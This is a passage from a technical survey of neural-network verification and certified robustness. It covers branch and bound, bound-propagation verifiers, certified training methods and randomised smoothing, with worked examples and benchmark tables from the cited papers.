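| Property | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
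| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

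The violation confirmed a discrepancy with the original table already seen in simulations, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. Each network has 300 ReLUs, but for each property, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged at most 69 across the networks tested. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often fixed all the others as active or inactive. The implementation checked the rounding error but used floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs weren't strictly guaranteed.

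### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u] and output h by adding a variable a:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h = 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h = z. For the first neuron of the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the two upper limits are h1 ≤ 2a and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a). A stable neuron is already linear, so it needs no binary variable.

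If a can take any value from 0 to 1, these constraints become the triangle relaxation. For example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, a = 0.75 allows the relaxed value h1 = 1.5 from the previous section. An integer-programming solver starts from this relaxation and then splits on the binary variables.

Tight bounds l and u make the relaxation tighter and show that some neurons are stable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore calculate quick interval bounds first and run a slower linear programme only where the sign of z is still uncertain. On a convolutional network for MNIST with 4,804 ReLUs, their verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, compared with 7.77 seconds without the interval step. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, it took 4,598 seconds, most of which went on computing bounds.

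This speed allowed them to calculate the exact robust accuracy of several MNIST classifiers, with no undecided images. The results also show how much an attack can miss. For a network trained for a radius of 0.1, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 95.89%, close to the true figure of 95.62%. For one trained for a radius of 0.4, PGD gave 60.78%, but the true figure was 51.02%.

### Branch and bound as a common framework

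Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers are versions of one algorithm. Branch and bound keeps a list of unsolved subproblems, which at first contains only the original query, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and split it.
2. For each part, compute a lower bound on the margin from a relaxation, and an upper bound by running the network on actual inputs.
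3. If an upper bound is negative, stop, because that input is a counterexample.
4. Discard each part whose lower bound is positive, and put the others on the list.

The property is proved once the list of subproblems is empty. The designer of a verifier chooses which subproblem to take next, how to split it and how to compute the bounds. Reluplex splits on neurons that need frequent repair, and its relaxation has only the flat upper limit h ≤ u, which gives y ≤ 4 at the start for the small network. Planet, another 2017 verifier, also splits on neurons but uses the triangle relaxation, which gives y ≤ 3.

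Bunel and colleagues put the methods in one framework, which let them change one component at a time. Their best method for small networks, BaBSB, estimates the bounds that would result from halving each input's range, then halves the range that helps most. On 188 ACAS Xu queries, it solved 98.40% within one hour, whereas Reluplex solved 79.26% within two hours. BaBSB matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. Part of this gain may come from the linear-programming solver, because BaBSB used Gurobi and Reluplex used a potentially slower open-source one.

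BaBSB took an average of 1.81 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but its tighter bounds left it far fewer subproblems to examine. But on larger MNIST networks, a method that recomputed the tightest bounds for every subproblem solved none of the easy queries within 100 seconds. BaBSR performed best on these networks. It uses rough bounds for the hidden neurons, scores every unstable neuron in a single backward pass, and splits on the one with the highest score.

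### Split constraints on graphics processors

Bunel and colleagues identified linear programming as the main bottleneck on large networks. Bound propagation is much faster and runs well on graphics processors, but in its ordinary form it ignores most of what a split implies. Consider the case of the small network where both neurons are inactive, so x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Ordinary bound propagation uses only the original square of inputs, which allows x1 = 1. But subtracting half of each expression from x1 leaves

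x1 − (x1 + x2)/2 − (x1 − x2)/2 = 0.

Neither subtracted expression is positive, so x1 can't be greater than 0. In a deeper network, later neurons could use this tighter bound.

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced, attaches a multiplier β to each split constraint, like the two halves in this calculation. As in the dual methods, any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound. The verifier improves them by gradient steps, together with the slopes of α-CROWN. With the best multipliers and slopes, the result equals that of a linear programme with the same split constraints and the same bounds on the hidden neurons. If the constraints of a case contradict one another, growing multipliers push the bound past every limit, which reveals that the case is empty. Earlier bound propagation missed many empty cases, so it needed a linear-programming solver to be complete.

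The table shows results for 100 robustness queries on one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per query. FSB is a branching rule that takes BaBSR's top few candidates, computes the bounds each split would give, and chooses the best split.

| Bounds and branching rule | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
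| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same branching rule, β-CROWN explored about 5,000 times as many branches per second as the linear-programming verifier, partly because of hardware, since the linear-programming verifier ran on ordinary processors. The averages understate the gain on the queries that β-CROWN solved. If each timeout counts as an hour, three timeouts account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average.

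A user can also stop the search early and keep the best bound so far. Wang and colleagues did this on an MNIST network with adversarial training and certified 70.5% of 200 images, at 21 seconds per image. A strong multi-neuron relaxation certified 44.5%, and a semidefinite method certified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. In this comparison, splitting the problem into small cases and computing a quick, loose bound for each certified more images than computing one slow, tight bound for the whole problem.

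### Cutting planes

An integer-programming solver easily settled some queries that the fast verifiers could not, sometimes without branching. Such solvers add cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every exact solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. The joint inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 from the previous section is a cutting plane for the small network, and with it the proof needs no branching.

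*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound-propagation method that could use general cutting planes. It gives each cutting plane a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for a split constraint. The cutting planes can link neurons in any layers, including their binary variables. An integer-programming solver with its own branching switched off generates the cutting planes on CPUs, while a GPU explores branches.

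GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every query in the oval20 benchmark, averaging less than five seconds per query. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many queries as the best tool in the 2021 competition. Its developers added it to the α,β-CROWN verifier, which also includes the optimised slopes and the split multipliers.

### The order of the search

A verifier can also save time by choosing which subproblem to examine first. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, give priority to subproblems that look likely to contain a counterexample. Their tool, Oliva, estimates this from how far the relaxed bound violates the property and how many splits the verifier has already made. Across 690 queries, it ran up to 25 times faster than existing methods on MNIST networks and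 up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

Most of the benefit was on false properties, because one counterexample ends the search and finding it early saves the remaining work. To prove a true property, a verifier has to close every branch, regardless of the order in which it visits them.

### Recording conflicts

Logic solvers also avoid work by recording combinations of choices that failed. Suppose a search proves that no violation can occur while neuron 3 is inactive and neuron 8 is active. The solver adds a conflict clause stating that neuron 3 is active or neuron 8 is inactive. Whenever a later branch makes neuron 3 inactive, the solver uses the clause to set neuron 8 to inactive without a split.

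Reluplex already used a simple form of conflict analysis. If, after eight nested splits, it finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. NeuralSAT, the verifier in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), adds a full system of clauses. After a conflict, it creates a new clause, returns to the second most recent decision that the clause mentions, and erases everything decided later.

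A clause that lists every split on a failed branch is no use within the same search tree, because every other branch differs from it in at least one of those splits. But it can help with a related query, where the search may split in a different order. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues keep clauses from one query to the next in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. A clause remains valid if the new query allows only inputs and outputs that the old one also allowed. For example, someone looking for the largest safe radius around an image can reuse clauses from a large radius at a smaller one, but not the reverse. Reusing clauses made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster on three tasks: finding such a radius, splitting the input set, and finding the smallest set of inputs that explains a decision.

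### Splitting inputs or neurons

The small network has only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges instead. If it cuts the square at x1 = 0, linear bound propagation gives bounds of 1.33 on the left half and 2.67 on the right. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives 1.8 and 2.4, so this proof also has three cases. A smaller input box tightens the bounds in every layer, whereas splitting on a neuron may leave the bounds in earlier layers unchanged.

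Splitting neurons works better when the margin is very small. Splitting the two neurons is enough to prove the exact limit, y ≤ 2. Cutting the square any number of times would not prove it with the same bounds, because any box that contains the corner (1, 1) gives an upper bound slightly above 2.

The choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons usually depends on the number of inputs. Halving every input's range once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. BaBSB also has to evaluate a possible split for every input before each choice. It did best on ACAS Xu but much worse than integer programming on the MNIST networks. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only neuron splits, on the grounds that input splits are inefficient in high dimensions.

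### Clipping the input set

Most fast verifiers compute bounds for the hidden neurons once, before the first split, and reuse them for every branch, because recomputing them takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, December 2025) describes a quicker way to update them. Bound propagation already produces linear constraints on the inputs, and the verifier can use these to discard inputs that cannot violate the property.

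In the small network, the first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2. An input with y > 2.5 must therefore have x1 > 0.5, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the square. On the part that remains, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−0.5, 2]. The upper line for each neuron becomes 0.8(z + 0.5), and adding the two gives

y ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without a split.

Zhou and colleagues call this method relaxed clipping because it keeps the remaining input region a box. For a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0, it finds each input's new limit by giving the other inputs the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy. On one network with three hidden layers, updating the hidden neurons' bounds took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, against 10 seconds for a full new pass.

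A second method, complete clipping, applies the constraint directly when it bounds a neuron, so it also excludes inputs that lie in the box but violate the constraint. With a single constraint, it can find the one multiplier it needs exactly by sorting a list of candidate values, whatever the number of inputs. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a comparison with Gurobi limited to ten iterations, each round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 for Gurobi, and gave bounds of similar accuracy.

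In the best case, the two methods reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. Zhou and colleagues also verified more properties on several competition benchmarks. Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN.

### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

All these techniques reduce the number of cases or the time per case, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of unstable neurons, which can be small even in a large network. The table gives averages per image from Tjeng and colleagues for MNIST at a radius of 0.1. The fourth column shows how many of the nine wrong labels the verifier ruled out using bounds alone, before the search began.

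| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Wrong labels ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained on a linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on a linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
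| One hidden layer, trained on a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture and number of parameters, but one took 39 times as long to verify as the other. The slowest network to verify has about a hundredth as many ReLUs as the largest. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the verification times either, because the largest network had slightly more of them than the slowest but took about a seventh of the time. For the largest network, the verifier had ruled out most of the wrong labels in advance.

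A larger radius usually makes more neurons unstable. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1, so a tenfold increase in radius multiplied the time by about 2,400. For another input, Reluplex needed 609 seconds to prove robustness at 0.025 but only 24 seconds to find a counterexample at 0.05. Bunel and colleagues likewise found that queries are hardest when the property holds or fails by a small margin. They also found that more inputs and wider layers add to the time, though they tested these effects on only 27 small networks.

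Training can offset the effect of the radius on verification time. Tjeng and colleagues verified four versions of the small convolutional network, each trained on a linear-programming bound for a different radius. The average verification times were 3.5, 7.3, 5.1 and 5.1 seconds at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, respectively.

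## Training networks so that they can be verified

A verifier takes a network's weights as given, but the developer who trains the network can choose weights that make the proof easier. In the small network, the interval bound on y is 4 although y never exceeds 2. To see where the excess comes from, replace the weight on x2 with a number w between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2), y = h1 + h2.

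The original network has w = 1. The true maximum of y is 2 for every w in this range. But interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so x2 can be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second, which gives a bound of 2 + 2w. Reducing w to 0.25 lowers the bound to 2.5, which proves the property without splitting or a tighter relaxation. It also changes the function the network computes, so the output at (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0.25. At w = 0, the output doesn't depend on x2.

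Ordinary training doesn't make such changes, because its loss depends only on the outputs at the training examples and not on the width of any bound. The widths grow quickly in a deep network. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers widen intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, while a ReLU layer roughly halves wide ones. Even at the low end, each such layer and the ReLU after it multiply the width by about 5, so four of these pairs multiply it by about 625. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the inputs an attack finds, but it can leave many neurons unstable.

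### The interval loss

Certified training uses a verifier's bound as the loss. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that the simplest bound works well. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), processes a training image x0 of class t as follows:

1. Pass the box of allowed inputs through the hidden layers with the interval rules given earlier. Storing each interval as a centre μ and a radius r means that an affine layer needs two matrix products instead of four. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
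2. At the last layer, subtract the weights and bias for class j from those for class t, and bound the difference in the same way. This gives a lower bound M(j) on the margin over class j. Bounding the two scores separately would be looser, because both depend on the same hidden neurons.
3. Compute the verified loss, L_ver = ln(1 + Σ exp(−M(j))), where the sum runs over every class except t.

Step 3 is the usual cross-entropy loss with each margin replaced by its lower bound, so L_ver is never below the true worst-case loss. If any M(j) is zero or negative, L_ver is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An L_ver below ln 2 therefore proves that the network is robust at that training image.

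The developer minimises κ·L_fit + (1 − κ)·L_ver, where L_fit is the loss on the unaltered image. Gowal and colleagues gradually lowered κ from 1 to 1/2 and raised ε from 0 to its target. They found that ε had to be raised gradually. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training.

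The network adapts to the bound during training. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.56% of test images for an IBP-trained network, and a much slower verifier based on integer programming raised this only to 32.04%. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports that certified networks have sparser activations, meaning more neurons output zero. A neuron that is inactive for every input in the box adds no width to the next layer's bounds.

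### Mixing attacks with bounds

In the small network, minimising the interval bound pushes w towards zero even though w has no effect on the true maximum. Müller and colleagues call this over-regularisation and blame it for the poor accuracy of IBP-trained networks. Their method, SABR, uses PGD to find an adversarial input and centres a box of radius λε on it, for some λ between 0 and 1. It moves the box just far enough to fit inside the allowed set, then computes interval bounds over the box instead of the whole set.

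Suppose PGD ends at (1, 0.2) in the small network and λ = 0.1. The box's centre moves to (0.9, 0.2), and intervals over this box give y ≤ 2 + 0.2w, which puts a tenth as much pressure on w as the whole square did. The reduction can be greater in larger networks. Müller and colleagues proved that, when the inputs to a ReLU layer are more often negative than positive, the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width.

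The small box may not contain the worst input, so a low SABR loss does not guarantee that the network is robust. A sound verifier must still certify the trained network.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, obtained a similar effect with a weighted average. Their MTL-IBP loss is

L_α = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver, with α between 0 and 1,

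where L_adv is the loss at the input that an attack found. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure IBP training. In the small network, with y as the loss and α = 0.1, the formula gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (2 + 2w) = 2 + 0.2w. This is exactly the SABR bound above.

De Palma and colleagues argue that being able to move smoothly between the two losses matters more than the particular formula. They also found that approximating the true worst-case loss more closely did not necessarily produce a better network. The best α depends partly on the verifier, since a small α preserves accuracy but makes the network harder to verify. For their CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation radius of 2/255, bound propagation alone certified 51.35% of test images and complete verification certified 63.24%, according to figures collected in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*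 (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

### Why looser bounds often train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations were worse for training, even though they certify more images on a fixed network. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each with the relaxation used to train it. Tightness in the table is how much each relaxation certified across many radii on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation.

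| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox: intervals for unstable neurons only | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN, with interval bounds on hidden neurons | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
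| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so the best possible weights for hBox must certify at least as many images as the best possible weights for intervals. Training with hBox certified fewer images, so it failed to find the best weights for hBox. Jovanović and colleagues offer two reasons why tighter relaxations are harder to train with.

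One problem is that CROWN's bounds can jump as the network's parameters change, because CROWN switches a neuron's lower line between slopes 0 and 1 depending on the neuron's input range. In one example, the output is ReLU(x + b) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1 for any b between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 when b is at most 0, but it drops to nearly 0 when b is just above 0. The gradient gives only the slope on one side of the jump, so gradient descent can't take the jump into account. Interval bounds give the correct minimum on both sides.

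The other is sensitivity. Interval bounds change piecewise linearly as the first layer's weights move along a gradient step, but DeepZ's slopes are ratios of bounds that depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add these ratios. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 under their formula. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

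Tightness still matters when the other properties stay the same. Widening every interval by 2 on each side before each ReLU reduced certified accuracy on MNIST from about 85% to 73%. The evidence that discontinuity and sensitivity cause the paradox is less direct, because the five relaxations differ in several ways at once. Changing a relaxation to improve one property usually worsened another, and none of the modified relaxations beat intervals. The paradox also has exceptions. CROWN with interval bounds on the hidden neurons slightly outperformed IBP in one of six settings, and methods that combine the two during training often do better than IBP alone.

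### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A developer can also limit how fast the network's output changes. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, then a margin of m at x0 proves robustness within a distance of m/K. K is called a Lipschitz constant, and a valid one can be found by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance. In the small network, each layer can double an ℓ∞ distance, so K = 4. Since y = 0 at the centre of the square, this gives y ≤ 4, the same bound that intervals give. The smallest valid constant is 2, which would give the exact bound, y ≤ 2.

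Designers of Lipschitz-constrained networks keep each layer's stretch small, often at most 1, so that the product of the layers' stretches gives a useful bound for the whole network. Certifying an image then takes only one run of the network. In an ℓ∞-distance network, for example, each neuron outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, plus a bias. No score can change faster than the input does, so the certified radius is half the margin. Jovanović and colleagues describe these networks as competitive but difficult to optimise. The method requires a special architecture, so it can't be applied to an ordinary network that is already trained.

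### What certified networks achieve

IBP is central to all the leading recent methods of certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The table gives Ladner and colleagues' full results for the six image classifiers mentioned in the first section, all trained with MTL-IBP. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer convolutional design, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 test images for each network.

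| Data set and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

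At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 timeouts among the 60,000 checks took about 830 hours.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is less than half the 73.71% accuracy that the best RobustBench network keeps under attack. Better verifiers could close very little of this gap. Only 1.34% of the checks on CNN-7 timed out, so its true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the RobustBench network was trained on far more images.

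The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy was wider on ImageNet in 2023. De Palma and colleagues cited 57.70% accuracy under attack for perturbations of up to 4/255. The best previous certified accuracy they cited was 9.54%, for perturbations of up to 1/255 on smaller versions of the images. Their own methods improved on that certified figure.

### Comparing training methods

Certified training raises certified accuracy but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so comparing one network per method can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. They tried 300 training configurations per method on each benchmark, used quick incomplete verifiers to select the promising ones, and ran α,β-CROWN on those. The table compares earlier published results on CIFAR-10 with points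 from the new fronts. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy.

| Method | Published, 2/255 | Retuned, 2/255 | Retuned, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84%, 52.85% | 71.40%, 55.54% | 52.59%, 35.09% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52%, 53.97% | 76.78%, 59.86% | 55.11%, 33.77% |
| SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 81.96%, 64.11% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 79.95%, 63.99% | 55.29%, 34.49% |

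The older methods gained most from tuning at 2/255, so part of the apparent progress since then came from weak baselines. *CTBENCH* had already reported that the advantage of recent methods shrinks when the baselines get a fair training schedule and well-tuned settings. SABR and MTL-IBP still lead at 2/255, but the four methods perform almost equally well at 8/255.

Researchers in this area commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their figures comparable. When they tuned on a fifth of the training set instead, every method did worse at 2/255. Some of that drop may come from having fewer training images.

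### The cost in accuracy

At 8/255, CNN-7 gets 43% of ordinary images wrong, so one could object that it is of little use whatever its guarantees. Unlike the defences broken in 2018 and 2020, a certificate holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only about a third of the test images have one at this radius.

Certified training has made more progress at small radii than at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 66.84% for the published IBP result in the table above to 83.54% for the best CNN-7 result in 2026, and certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 66.04%. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose only from the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018 to 35.49%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled and urge researchers to focus on them.

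Theory doesn't settle whether the loss of accuracy is avoidable. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a proof that networks certified with intervals are universal approximators, meaning they can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof shows that suitable networks exist, but not that training can find them. The paper also cites a later result that interval certification has fundamental limits.

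Developers can certify networks with less computation, even if they can't yet make certified networks much more accurate. Kaulen and colleagues found that reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

The objection is also mainly about image classifiers. Katz and colleagues proved properties of collision-avoidance networks that had only five inputs and had not undergone certified training.

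## Statistical guarantees from random sampling

Certified training makes a network easier to bound, but bounding is still difficult on large images such as ImageNet photographs. Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network by building a new classifier, which returns the class the network predicts most often across many noisy copies of an input. The method then proves that the new classifier is robust.

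### The smoothed classifier

Start with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g labels an input x with the class that f is most likely to choose after Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ changes every pixel independently:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c).

Suppose the top class has probability at least pA and every other class has probability at most pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then gives the same class to every input within a distance

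R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. The distance is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ. All anyone knows about f is that it answers A on at least 90% of the noise around x. The worst possible f therefore answers B on the remaining 10%, placed wherever it will count most after the shift. The noise around x + δ is densest, relative to the noise around x, far out in the direction of δ. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best statistical tests, the worst f thus answers B beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, this f answers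 A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the worked example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.61, and a shift of 0.64, which is R, lowers it to one half.

Two earlier proofs gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius than theirs from the class probabilities alone, because the worst-case f could exist. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size or design. But f must recognise noisy images for the vote to be accurate, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same noise.

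### Sampling and its ceiling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower bound pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001, and set pB = 1 − pA.
4. If pA is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

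A lower bound of 0.9 takes about 90,300 votes out of 100,000.

Even if all n copies agree, the best lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), which is less than 1. This limits the radius however robust g is. The table gives the limit for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Highest lower bound on pA | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
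| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

More noise raises the ceiling more cheaply than more samples do, but it also hides more of the image.

Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs, taking 110 seconds for each. Prediction alone needs fewer copies. Running the network on 100 copies of an image took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain by finding a change within the certified radius that leaves the vote almost tied.

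### What the certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to g, and f may still change its answer within the radius. For the small network from the first section, let f label an input "within the limit" when y ≤ 2.5, and let σ = 0.5. At the centre of the square, 99.4% of noisy copies get that label, which gives a radius of about 1.2. The corners are 1.41 away, so the certificate doesn't extend to them. At the corner (1, 1), where y is 2, noise pushes 38% of copies over the limit. g's vote there depends largely on inputs outside the square, which the original property doesn't cover. By contrast, the case splits in the section on exact verification proved y ≤ 2.5 for the network itself at every point of the square.

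The certificate for each input also has a chance of at most α of being false. For 500 images and α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. A system in use can't evaluate g exactly either, so each prediction has a separate small chance of differing from g's true output.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Most of the certified accuracies in earlier sections use the ℓ∞ norm. If each of d pixel values changes by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. This conversion is the best possible for Gaussian noise, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the class probabilities can't certify any region that extends beyond the ℓ2 ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At σ = 0.25, the largest ℓ2 radius that 100,000 samples can certify is 0.95.

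They hoped that other kinds of noise would work for other norms. But in 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that for ℓ∞, whatever kind of noise is used, a guarantee that holds for every f requires the standard deviation of the noise on almost every pixel to grow in proportion to ε√d.

Higher resolution partly makes up for this. Doubling an image's width and height doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. A classifier can therefore tolerate about twice the σ, which leaves the ℓ∞ radius roughly unchanged.

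### Results on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. The table gives the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues reported, with each radius converted to ℓ∞ for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Equivalent ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 1.31/255 |
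| 3.0 | 12% | 1.97/255 |

The classifier used for the first row classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and the one used for the last row 44%. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for the third row, but the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that noise level is 1.91, so the radius in that row must come from more noise or more samples.

The third row implies at least 19% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, about twice the 9.54% that De Palma and colleagues cited. The comparison is rough because the image sizes differ and only the 9.54% figure is deterministic.

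Later gains came largely from better ways of handling the noise. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues passed each noisy copy through a ready-made diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images, and gave the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem allows any f, so the two models together can serve as the base classifier. This raised certified accuracy to 71% at a radius of 0.5 with no new training, but every vote also requires running the diffusion model.

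### Conformal sets in verification tools

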